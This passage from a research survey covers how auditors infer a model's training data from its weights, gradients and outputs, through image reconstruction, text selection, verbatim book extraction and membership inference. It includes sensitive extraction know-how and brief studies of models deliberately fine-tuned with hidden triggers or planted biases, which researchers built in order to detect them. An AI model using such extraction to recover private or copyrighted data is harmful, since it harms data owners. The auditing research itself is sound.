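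Noise can also make the developer's model worse. Under simplified assumptions, Ren and Zhang show that it can leave the final loss above the best achievable value, and that the upper limit on this gap grows with the square of the noise level. To reduce the gap, they propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that training still moves in a useful direction. If such methods work well, developers could hide their data from an auditor with less damage to the model.

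### Updates that anyone can download

Some volunteer-run projects give outsiders the access that companies withhold. Participants in the Covenant-72B run used a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to post the credentials for reading their uploaded updates, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). An auditor could collect the updates during training without asking the participants for access.

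The archive would also be affordable to store. After compression, each upload in the Covenant-72B run was about 2 gigabytes. The run's 1.1 trillion tokens correspond to roughly 93,000 accepted uploads, or about 180 terabytes. That is about 40 times the size of the training text, compared with 1,700 times for an uncompressed log of the 7B Olmo run.

But recovering text from these uploads would be very difficult. Each upload is computed from 11.8 million tokens, which is 1,440 times the model's hidden dimension. The software also rounds each value it keeps to one of four levels (2 bits). It carries what it discards, slightly reduced, into later rounds, so an upload can contain traces of text from earlier rounds as well as the current one.

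There was also little secret text to recover, because the main training data came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. The open question was whether each participant had trained on its assigned share. The organisers' loss test already addressed that, though it covered only some participants in each round and used small samples of text. A participant who trained on the assigned text plus some of their own could probably have passed, since the upload would still have lowered the loss on the assigned text.

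Participants in the run described in *Agora* had less to work with, because each held only one stage of the model and nobody had the full set of weights. DAGER needs the embedding table and the first layers to test candidate tokens, so a participant with only a later stage couldn't use it. A participant with the first stage would normally receive the text directly and wouldn't need to reconstruct it.

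## Can training images be recovered from a finished network's weights?

An auditor who arrives after training usually has only the final weights. For some small image classifiers, the weights alone are enough to recover some of the training images. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered dozens of images this way, without knowing any of the data in advance.

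### Weights as a sum of gradients

The networks sort images into two classes, such as animals and vehicles. The output is a single number, positive for one class and negative for the other. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs for which the output is zero. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, further training still lowers the loss by pushing the outputs away from zero. The images closest to the boundary, which are said to be on the *margin*, have the largest losses, so over time they cause nearly all of the change in the weights.

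Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe where this leads. In certain networks, the weights approach a direction in which

θ = λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + … + λₙyₙgₙ

- θ is the list of all the network's weights.
- yᵢ is the label of training image i, either 1 or −1.
- gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on image i, computed with the final weights. The gradients in earlier sections were of the loss.
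- λᵢ is the share that image i contributes. It is never negative, and it is zero for every image that isn't on the margin.

For example, suppose a network has one neuron and outputs v × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), or zero if the part in brackets is negative. Its only training example is (3, 4), with label 1, and training ends with w = (3, 4) and v = 5. The gradient entries for w₁ and w₂ are v times the inputs, which gives 15 and 20. The entry for v is the part in brackets, 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. Multiplying (15, 20, 25) by λ = 0.2 gives (3, 4, 5), which are the network's weights.

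The theorems cover ReLU networks that have no shortcuts between layers and no biases after the first layer. They also assume that training continues forever in infinitely small steps, so a real network satisfies the equation only approximately.

An observer with the weights can compute the output's gradient for any image, so the unknowns are the images, their labels and their shares. Haim and colleagues search for them much as in gradient matching, but with the weights in place of an observed gradient. They start with at least twice as many noise images as they think the training set contained, and label half of them 1 and half −1. They then adjust the pixels and the shares to minimise

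‖θ − (λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + …)‖²

with penalties for negative shares and for pixel values outside the permitted range.

### How many images the search recovers

The main experiments used 500 small colour photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection and 500 handwritten digits. The networks had three fully connected layers and trained for a million passes over the data. The photograph classifier was right on 78 percent of new images.

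Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with 1,000 candidates each, then displayed the 45 best results for each network. These images were slightly noisy but very close to the originals. However, the researchers needed to compare the 100,000 candidates with the real training images to find them.

Nearly all the good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the equation predicts. An image far from the boundary has a share of zero, so failing to recover it is no evidence that the developer didn't use it. The method worked much better when the first layer's starting weights were far smaller than usual.

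Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) removed that restriction in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* by using *weight decay*, a common penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Training settles when this pull balances the pull of the data. If c is the strength of the penalty, then

c × θ + the sum of the loss gradients = 0

The loss gradient for each image is a multiple of the output's gradient on that image, so the weights are again a weighted sum of output gradients. This version doesn't depend on the slow approach to the margin, and it works for networks that predict a number instead of a class. It also let Buzaglo and colleagues recover images from a small convolutional network, which Haim and colleagues had found difficult.

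Buzaglo and colleagues recovered more training images from classifiers with more classes. Of 500 training photographs, they recovered 101 from a network with ten classes and 40 from one with two. They counted an image as recovered if its structural similarity to the original was above 0.4. They suggest this is because more classes put more images on the margin.

Recovery gets harder as the training set grows. In tests with two classes and networks of different widths, the researchers could recover all of a set of 10 images, but at most 8 percent of a set of 500. They recovered only some images, at lower quality, from their largest set of 5,000, which is a tenth of the usual CIFAR-10 training set.

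A more realistic case is *transfer learning*, in which a developer adapts a large pretrained model to a new task. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) study it in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. The pretrained model turns each photograph into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the developer trains only a small classifier on these embeddings. Oz and colleagues apply the search to the classifier to recover embeddings, then look for a photograph that would produce each one.

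When classifiers were trained on 100 photographs of food, plants or animals, many reconstructions clearly resembled the originals in subject and appearance. Most of the classifiers were right on more than 95 percent of new images, so good performance didn't prevent recovery. But turning one embedding into a photograph took about half an hour on a data-centre graphics card. For CLIP, one of the pretrained models, an image generator produced the pictures, and it could make a realistic one even from a poorly recovered embedding.

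Oz and colleagues also found a way to choose candidates without seeing the training set. Good candidates from different searches tend to lie close together, so they grouped 25,000 candidates, averaged each of the 45 largest groups and turned only those averages into pictures. An auditor could do the same. Agreement between searches helps filter out noise, but it doesn't prove a shared result was in the training data.

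| Study | Network | Images in the main tests | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues | Fully connected, two classes | 500 | 1,000 |
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Fully connected, up to ten classes | 500 | 5,000 |
| Oz and colleagues | Small classifier on a pretrained model | 100 | 2,000 |

For sets larger than 100, Oz and colleagues compared only embeddings and didn't produce pictures. They had little success with single-layer linear classifiers, which are common in transfer learning. They also didn't test models with every weight fine-tuned.

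### Other datasets that fit the same weights

The photograph classifier has about 4.1 million weights, and each gives one equation. The 500 images and their shares contain about 1.5 million unknown numbers. Because there are more equations than unknowns, Haim and colleagues thought the weights might hold enough information to recover the images, but they couldn't prove that only the real images would satisfy the equations.

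In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove that many other datasets fit too. They show how to replace one training example with two invented ones without disturbing the equation. In the one-neuron network, the real example is (3, 4) and its share is 0.2. Choose a direction at right angles to it, such as (4, −3), and take one step each way:

(3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1)

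(3, 4) − (4, −3) = (−1, 7)

Each new point gets half of the original share, or 0.1. The output's gradient is (35, 5, 25) at the first point and (−5, 35, 25) at the second. These gradients add up to (30, 40, 50), and multiplying by 0.1 gives (3, 4, 5), the same weights as before. Steps ten times as long give the points (43, −26) and (−37, 34), which also satisfy the equation. The equation therefore doesn't even determine how many training examples there were.

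The general rule, called the splitting lemma, allows steps of different lengths α and β in opposite directions. The first new point gets β/(α + β) of the original share and the second gets α/(α + β), so their weighted average is still the original example. Both points must keep the original's class and activate the same neurons. As long as the same neurons are active, the output's gradient changes linearly with the input, so the weighted changes at the two points cancel. A companion lemma merges two examples into their weighted average under similar conditions.

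In larger networks, moving a point too far usually switches a neuron on or off. But Refael and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, a point can be moved any distance if some direction is at right angles to all the training data. Such a direction always exists when there are fewer images than numbers per image, and the 500 photographs had 3,072 numbers each. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, the network learns to ignore it, so an invented image can have any value there. The invented points also give the same outputs as the originals, so knowing how far the real images are from the boundary doesn't help the observer.

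A prior rules out some of these datasets. If both inputs in the small example must be between 0 and 10, the observer can reject (−1, 7). But half a step each way gives (5, 2.5) and (1, 5.5), which are within the limits and still fit.

*On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024), by Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues, describes another source of ambiguity. Some networks give the same output for an image and its mirror image, so both fit the equation equally well. In tests on sets of 50 and 100 images, the search often drifted towards a blend of the two, which might be less useful to an auditor than a mirrored photograph. Making the search favour natural-looking images produced much better reconstructions of digits.

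### Does the search find the wrong dataset in practice?

Even when other solutions exist, a search won't necessarily end at one of them. Refael and colleagues tested this with a network trained on 500 artificial points, all at distance 1 from the origin. They started the search from candidates at various distances, to represent observers with different amounts of knowledge about the data. Every run satisfied the equation about equally well, but the recovered points were further from the real ones when the search started at the wrong distance. An observer looking only at the fit couldn't have told which runs were more accurate.

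In a further test on CIFAR-10, every pixel value was shifted by a secret amount. After a shift of 0.5, the search recovered vague features of a few images, and after a shift of 5 it failed completely. Many of the results looked like averages of several training images, as the merging lemma would suggest.

This second test is weaker evidence than it appears. Refael and colleagues took the network from Haim and colleagues and changed its first-layer biases so that it would treat shifted images as it had treated the originals, rather than training new networks on the shifted images. In general, this isn't equivalent to retraining from a shifted starting point, although they describe it that way. In the one-neuron network, the equation requires the weights to point towards the training example. Shifting the example usually changes that direction, but changing a bias doesn't change the weights.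 The altered network may therefore no longer satisfy the equation for the shifted images, which could explain part of the failure.

Refael and colleagues also conclude that longer training makes recovery harder. This rests on a theorem about how far an example can be split when the weights satisfy the equation only approximately. The guaranteed distance has the form

a ÷ (ε + b × γ)

where ε is the remaining error in the equation, γ measures how far the data extends in its flattest direction, and a and b depend on the network. If the data is completely flat in some direction, γ is zero, and halving the error doubles the guaranteed distance. A better-trained network can therefore fit more distant false datasets.

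Experiments, however, suggest that longer training helps reconstruction. Haim and colleagues got better results from it, although 10,000 passes worked nearly as well as a million. In one of Oz and colleagues' tests, the number of good recoveries rose after about 1,000 training steps and began to level off at about 2,000, while accuracy was still improving. These results can be consistent with Refael and colleagues' conclusion, because longer training makes the real data fit more precisely, which helps a search that starts in the right region, but also allows distant alternatives to fit. Refael and colleagues didn't test different lengths of training, so their conclusion applies mainly to an observer without a useful prior.

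### An observer who knows every example but one

Knowing much more about the data can remove most of this ambiguity. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) study an observer who knows the training method and every training example except one.

For simple models such as linear regression, this observer can recover the missing example exactly. Suppose the taxi model also has a fixed starting fare, which acts as a bias, and the developer trains the model until the loss is as low as possible. The gradients of all the rides then add up to zero. If the known rides' gradients add up to −6 and −2 for the two weights and −2 for the bias, the missing ride's gradient must be 6, 2 and 2. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 3 kilometres and one bag. The bias gradient is twice the error, so the model's estimate was €1 too high, and subtracting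 €1 from it gives the actual fare. If two rides were missing, the same calculation would give only a blend of them.

Such a direct calculation isn't possible for neural networks, so Balle and colleagues train thousands of copies of the network, each on the known data plus a different stand-in for the missing image. They then train a second network to reconstruct the stand-in from a copy's weights, and apply it to the real model's weights. They measure success by the average squared pixel error, which they compare with the error of the most similar image the observer already has.

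For CIFAR-10, the reconstructions had an average error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0291 for the most similar known image. The method worked just as well when the training set contained 50,000 other images, so one image can be recovered even when it is among many. But the classifiers were tiny, with about 55,000 weights, and the observer knew their starting weights. Without the starting weights, the error rose to 0.0931, far worse than choosing the most similar known image. In a similar test on handwritten digits, even five million copies of the network didn't make up for not knowing the starting weights.

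Balle and colleagues call this observer unrealistic, and chose it because a defence that stops it should also stop weaker ones. An auditor is rarely in this position, because a developer who has hidden one document may have hidden thousands, so the rest of the training set is usually in dispute too. Training thousands of copies of a large model is also infeasible. The closest realistic case is a small fine-tuning run that starts from public weights, where the auditor has already confirmed nearly all the data.

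### Checking a declared dataset against the weights

Even if an auditor confirmed that a dataset supplied by the developer satisfies the equation, that wouldn't prove the developer had trained the network on it. The developer has the real data, so it could merge or split examples to produce a false set that fits equally well. Refael and colleagues didn't try to make such substitutes look like real photographs, and an auditor might notice crude ones.

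Leaving data out would be even easier. Suppose the one-neuron network had also trained on (6, 8), with the same label. The network outputs 250 at (6, 8) and 125 at (3, 4), so (6, 8) isn't on the margin and its share is zero. The developer could declare only (3, 4), and the equation would still hold exactly. The declared example would be genuine, and the auditor would have no sign that another was missing.

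A close match between a reconstruction and a particular photograph is better evidence, especially if the two share details that other pictures of the same subject lack. But among 100,000 candidate reconstructions, some will resemble almost any picture by chance. The auditor should therefore also check how closely the candidates match similar photographs that the developer couldn't have used. An auditor who already has the suspect photograph can skip the search and test how well that photograph fits the weights.

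## What do a language model's weights show about its training data?

The searches that recover photographs from small classifiers adjust the pixels gradually, which doesn't work for tokens. Developers also train language models on far more data, relative to their size, than those classifiers. Researchers therefore search public text for passages that would have changed the weights in the same way as the training data, prompt the model to reproduce text it has memorised, or work out which subjects a round of fine-tuning covered.

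### How much text fits in the weights?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Writing down one token takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, someone with the model needs only 1 bit per token, or 64 bits, to write down the sequence, so the model has memorised the other 640.

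The models had between 100,000 and 20 million weights. As the training sets grew, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

The same rate can be applied to a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens:

8 billion weights × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

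28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

That is one bit for every 520 tokens. Morris and colleagues put the training text at about 7 terabytes, or a little under 4 bits per token. The model could therefore store at most about 0.05 percent of the text word for word, even if it stored nothing else.

The rate varies between experiments. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts earlier estimates at 2 to 4 bits per weight, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 in a different set-up. But even if all 16 bits of every weight held training text, the model would have only one bit for every 117 tokens. Most of the pretraining corpus therefore isn't in the final weights, so an auditor can't rebuild it from them.

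Fine-tuning data is much smaller than pretraining data. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights has room for about 17,000 bits per token of a dataset with 10,000 short texts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2 bits per weight for adapters (the small matrices that LoRA adds) on a model with 1.5 billion weights. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million weights could hold about five million tokens of ordinary text, although training may not use all that room.

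### Searching public text for a match

Companies often release a model both before and after fine-tuning but keep the fine-tuning data private. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, a method for this situation. SELECT subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned ones and searches a public corpus for texts that would push the weights in the direction of the difference.

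Let θ₀ be the base weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned weights, and g(x) the gradient of text x at the base weights. SELECT looks for the set of texts that maximises

−(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + …) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient, though the paper leaves it out. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so SELECT builds one up:

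1. For a classification task, the fine-tuned model labels every text in the corpus, because the real labels are unknown.
2. SELECT computes each text's gradient for the model's last layer only, which is much cheaper than the full gradient. It then shrinks this gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves the dot products.
3. It picks the text whose gradient best fits the difference in the weights.
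4. It adds that gradient to a running total, then picks the text that gives the new total the best fit. It repeats this step until the set is large enough.

In the taxi model, the weights went from (1, 2) to (1.11, 2.02), a difference of (0.11, 0.02). The first ride pushes the weights in the direction (24, 8) and the second in the direction (−2, −4). Together they give (22, 4), which is exactly the direction the weights moved. A search that keeps a running total can therefore find both rides, even though the second looks like a bad match on its own because it pushes both weights in the opposite direction.

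The printed formula wouldn't do this, because a sum of separate scores is always highest for the texts with the highest individual scores. The running total matters only if the method compares directions, as gradient matching for images does with cosine similarity. The code presumably compares directions, since SELECT and individual ranking gave very different results.

The example also shows how the search can go wrong. The invented ride of 5.5 kilometres with one bag pushes the weights in the direction (11, 2), which is a perfect match on its own. If the corpus contained that ride, SELECT would pick it before either of the real ones.

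Gradients change during training, but the auditor has only the first and last checkpoints. SELECT therefore creates artificial checkpoints along a straight line between them. In the taxi model, the halfway point would be (1.055, 2.01). SELECT compares the texts' gradients with the remaining distance to the final weights at each checkpoint and combines the scores. Real training rarely follows a straight line, so the artificial checkpoints only roughly approximate the real ones.

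### A substitute for the training data

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, to classify texts, and two Llama 3.2 models to predict web text. They trained each model on 10,000 examples of up to 64 tokens. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000 others, such as Wikipedia passages, and trained the base model on those 1,000.

The table compares the results with those for 1,000 random texts, for the 1,000 texts with the best individual scores, and for the true data. It gives accuracy for classification. *Perplexity* measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

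| Test | Random texts | Best individual scores | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 48.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBpedia, 14 categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 20.5% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDb, 2 sentiments (accuracy) | 55.2% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (perplexity) | 3.31 | 9.93 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (perplexity) | 4.15 | 20.97 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

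Ranking texts individually did worse than choosing texts at random, probably because the top texts were too similar to each other. SELECT did much better than both. But on the 1B Llama model, choosing the most predictable texts in the pool gave a perplexity of 2.63, almost as good as SELECT's 2.61. The gap was larger on the 3B model, where SELECT gave 2.30 and the most predictable texts gave 2.76.

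The texts that SELECT chose for the Llama models were hardly more similar to the true data than random texts were. To measure similarity, the researchers represented each text's meaning as a list of numbers and calculated how far one set would have to move to match the other. On the 3B model, this distance was 1.329 for SELECT and 1.331 for random texts. The two sets also shared about the same proportion of their vocabulary with the true data. The researchers suggest that the pool already closely resembled the true data, but the distance was larger than in any of the classification tests.

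On AG News, SELECT reduced the distance from 1.11 to 1.07. In a separate check, a set of only true examples scored 0.685, so SELECT closed only about a tenth of the gap. SELECT finds texts that can substitute for the training data, which is useful to someone who wants to copy the model, but an auditor who treated those texts as the developer's data would be wrong about nearly all of them.

In another test, Morris and colleagues mixed the true examples into the pool. As their share rose from about 10 to about 90 percent, the retrained model became more accurate and the selected texts became more similar to the true data. They conclude that an observer may be able to find leaked training data this way. But random selection would also improve as the share rose, and the researchers did not measure how many true examples SELECT picked.

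SELECT might be better at showing what kind of data a developer used. When the researchers tried seven pools, accuracy on each classification task was highest with texts from that task's own dataset. On AG News, for example, AG News stories gave 81.8 percent accuracy and Rotten Tomatoes film reviews gave 36.3 percent. An auditor could narrow down the type of training data by comparing pools in the same way. But the differences can be small. Wikipedia passages gave 79.2 percent on AG News, and on DBpedia they came within a percentage point of the task's own data.

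The method also tolerates some uncertainty about the optimiser. AdamW's rescaling generally makes the span test fail, but it only weakened SELECT. On the 1B Llama model, perplexity was about 2.0 when the original fine-tuning used plain gradient descent and about 2.5 when it used AdamW, compared with 3.4 for random texts.

### Getting a model to recite its training text

Verbatim extraction recovers text more directly. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word, which requires only prompt access. A long exact continuation is strong evidence that the model trained on those words, as long as it couldn't have worked them out without seeing them. Morris and colleagues point out that a model can complete a sum it has never seen, and that a suitable prompt can make it produce almost any text.

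They also tested extraction on web text after carefully removing duplicates. Models trained on very small sets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on large sets completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, probably because the text they completed was predictable.

Well-known books are easier to extract, probably because a model trains on the same words many times in copies and quotations from across the internet. A novel of about 130,000 tokens needs only about half a million bits, so the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier calculation has room for about 60,000 novels if it stores nothing else.

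*RECAP* (2025) tested extraction on OLMo-2-32B, a model with publicly documented training data. Public-domain books known to be in that data were highly extractable. In tests on smaller models, books outside the training data produced no substantial matches, and even books the models had memorised often came out only in fragments.

Commercial models can also recite books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting whole books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a few cases. The researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study had found Llama 3.1 70B to have memorised heavily, so their success rate doesn't apply to ordinary books. Where they recovered only part of a book, they claim only that the model trained on that part. This is sensible, because a model could have learned a famous chapter from a website that quoted it.

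An auditor needs a comparison text that the model can't have seen, and such a text is hard to find. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses a book published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. But according to the paper, a new book may quote older texts that were in the data.

Failure to extract a document from a model is weak evidence that the developer didn't train on it. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a statistical test could tell training texts from new ones with a score of 0.97 out of 1, even though the model couldn't reproduce any of the training texts.

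### Finding out what fine-tuning taught

An auditor doesn't need the exact training text to learn what kind of data a developer used. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject often leaves traces that are detectable even when the model is writing about something else.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the base and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary web pages, record which next tokens the fine-tuned model favours more than the base model does, and count which of these come up most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking, for instance, may score "cake" higher than the base model does, even on a page about something else. The method needs only the models' scores for each token, so a developer could allow the test without releasing the weights.

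The method still worked when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the hidden subject. One model had learned false claims about baking cakes and about writing comments in Python code. The method separated the baking words from the coding words and found a third group, made up of word fragments in capital letters. These came from the headings of the artificial documents used for training, so the traces revealed the format of the data as well as its subjects. The method did less well on a model with many planted biases, where it found words related to about a third of them.

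*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two models' internal activations instead of their outputs. An AI agent given these differences could identify the subject of the fine-tuning even when the fine-tuned model was compared with the original base model, before any chat training, so an auditor may not need the version from just before the suspicious fine-tuning. However, Kocher and colleagues found that this method worked less well when the developer mixed in unrelated data.

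In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) find the main directions in which certain weight matrices each changed during fine-tuning. They then run a million chat transcripts through the model to see which ones line up most strongly with each direction. GPT-5.1 summarises what those transcripts have in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions involved emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also used emoji more often when the researchers tested it.

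OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could compare the directions with the data. They classified samples of 3,000 examples from two stages of fine-tuning. Midjourney, which appears in the table, is an image generator.

| Subject | Share of OLMo's fine-tuning data | Directions found |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney prompts | 0.10–0.13% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.07–0.13% | 1 |
| Poetry | 0.97–1.27% | 3 |
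| Politics | 1.74–3.74% | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4.84–7.74% | 15 |

Poetry was about ten times as common as Midjourney prompts but produced the same number of directions, and politics produced none. The smallest shares are uncertain because they rest on two to four examples per sample. Even so, an auditor couldn't use the number of directions to estimate how much data on a subject a developer had used, or conclude that a subject was absent because no direction matched it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that some data doesn't change a model's behaviour much. OLMo had plenty of mathematics in its fine-tuning data but solved only 8.5 percent of problems on a standard school mathematics test. The method also misses any subject that doesn't appear in the transcripts.

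### Asking a model about weights

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They made 4,760 small fine-tuned versions of a base model. Each version brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100.

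On Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming the hidden topic, compared with 1.21 when the researchers asked the model what it had been trained on. In a second experiment, the researchers trained each version on 100 made-up news stories about one event. A different adapter scored 4.22 for stating the headline, which never appeared in the stories.

But each adapter worked only for the kind of fine-tuning it was trained on. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics. An adapter trained to find the secret codes got none of the 100 right on any of the five models tested. An auditor would therefore need to know roughly what kind of fine-tuning to look for. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets might help.

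General-purpose models can sometimes identify the kind of text a language model was trained on from its weights, without being specially trained to do so. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes experiments in which Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the middle layers of three small language models. Astra correctly identified the training text as Python code, romanised Japanese or English in all six attempts.

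Kundu trained three similar models and repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude answered "English" all 15 times, so it was right only in the five attempts on the English model. It decided against code for the Python model even though it had estimated that this model distinguished about 75 to 100 different characters, compared with 26 to 38 for the other two. In another test, Claude read the weights of small image generators that drew circles, squares or triangles. In 11 of 21 attempts, it said they drew handwritten digits, a common choice for small training experiments.

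Claude was better at working out what a network does. In all 15 attempts, it found the parts of the language models that copy earlier text, using only the weights. In all six attempts at another task, it identified which of two fine-tuned models had learned to agree with the user, although there were only three pairs of models. The two studies used different networks and few attempts, so we can't tell from them which model reads weights better. But their results show that an auditor shouldn't trust a model's plausible answer about training data without testing the same model on networks whose training data is known.

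A model trained specifically to read weights can be very accurate at a narrower task. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to predict the outputs of small transformers, and it reached 99 percent accuracy on transformers it hadn't seen. This tested its ability to predict the transformers' computation, not to identify the text they trained on. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that a trained specialist's success isn't evidence that general-purpose models have the same ability.

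### Estimating the size of the dataset

Researchers have made less progress on estimating how much data a developer used. Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that earlier models for reading weights mostly predicted training settings and test performance. The amount of data is hard to estimate from the size of the change in the weights, because that change also depends on the learning rate and on how many times the developer repeated the same examples.

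How much a model has memorised may be a better guide to the size of its training dataset, since a model of a given size memorises less about each example as the dataset grows. Morris and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights, on different numbers of short texts. A simple test for telling training texts from new ones scored 0.96 with 19 million texts, 0.71 with 77 million and 0.55 with 171 million, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An auditor with some confirmed training texts could in principle run the same test and use the score to estimate the size of the dataset.

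Morris and colleagues didn't propose or test this use. It would work only for fairly small datasets. The largest of these sets contained about 7 tokens per weight, if each text had 64 tokens as in their other experiments. They predict that the test is no better than guessing at 100 or more tokens per weight, and the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier calculation had almost 1,900 tokens per weight.

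## Can gradients prove that a particular document was used?

An author who suspects that a developer trained on their novel can give the text to an auditor. The auditor then doesn't need to reconstruct it and can use membership inference to test whether it was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues described an early version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) that used only the model's predictions. They trained a second model to detect how a classifier's predictions on its training data differ from its predictions on other data. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where a person's inclusion is itself sensitive information.

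An auditor with the model's weights can compute a document's gradient and use it to test whether the model was trained on that document. Such tests work well on small models trained many times on the same data. But on a model trained on 400 million captioned images, the one gradient-based test in a carefully matched comparison did barely better than guessing. Even an accurate test may not prove that a developer used a particular document, because the test's error rate for that document is usually unknown.

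### Why training data should have smaller gradients

If the developer keeps training the taxi model on its two rides until the loss stops falling, the weights settle at 2.8 and 0.6, which give exactly €9 for the first ride and €4 for the second. Both errors are zero, so both gradients are zero. For a ride that wasn't in the training data, 2 kilometres with one bag for €7, the estimate is €6.20 and the gradient is (−3.2, −1.6).

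But a ride of 4 kilometres with three bags for €13 also has a gradient of zero, because the model happens to predict its price correctly. A small gradient therefore shows that the model fits an example, but the model may also fit examples it wasn't trained on.

Large models rarely fit all their training data exactly, so some tests use the gradient's direction as well as its size. In *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) expect gradients on training data to point in similar directions and gradients on other data to be noisier. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan and Grover (2026) instead take one step that raises the loss on the candidate text, then measure how far the model's internal values move. They found these values move less for training texts the model has memorised.

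Researchers usually summarise a test by its *AUC*, the chance that a random training example gets a higher score than a random example from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Before accusing anyone, an auditor also needs to know the test's *detection rate*, which is the share of training examples it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, which is the share of other examples it flags by mistake.

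### Learning from confirmed examples

The gMINT test requires the developer to give the auditor a set of confirmed training examples. The auditor computes gradients for these and for examples from elsewhere, then trains a small network to tell the two groups apart. The auditor then uses that network to classify the disputed example. *gMINT* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect detection on four image datasets.

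Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues (2025), in *Is My Text in Your AI Model?*, tried the method on text classifiers, using seven models with 13 to 340 million weights and six datasets of news, encyclopaedia articles, reviews and tweets. With 2,500 texts in each group, the AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00. With 750, it fell as low as 0.71, on the smallest model. These models were trained on the same data 50 times over, whereas developers often train a language model on most of its pretraining text only once. The paper also doesn't report detection rates at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

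GradAudit, the method that Zhu and colleagues developed, is for models that handle images and text together. It also needs confirmed examples, 200 by default, and works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of the confirmed training pairs (an image and its text) in the model's last three layers, and cut each gradient matrix into rows and columns.
2. Average each row and each column over the confirmed training pairs.
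3. Keep only the rows and columns where training pairs point clearly closer to this average than outside pairs do.
4. Score the disputed pair by how closely its gradient points in the same direction as the average there.

The table shows results for each model on 1,000 training pairs and 1,000 pairs that were not in its training data. The two Qwen2-VL models were fine-tuned on just 1,000 pairs, and the other rows show results for pretraining data.

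| Model | Weights | Source of the outside pairs | AUC | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 200 million | Another dataset | 0.665 | 23.8% |
| PubmedCLIP | 151 million | Same dataset | 0.810 | 26.3% |
| BLIP-ITM | 200 million | Same dataset | 0.872 | 49.2% |
| LLaVA-Med | 7.3 billion | Another dataset | 0.661 | 13.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.2 billion | Same dataset | 0.637 | 21.5% |
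| Qwen2-VL, medical images | 2.3 billion | Same dataset | 0.801 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, fashion photographs | 2.3 billion | Same dataset | 0.927 | 66.8% |

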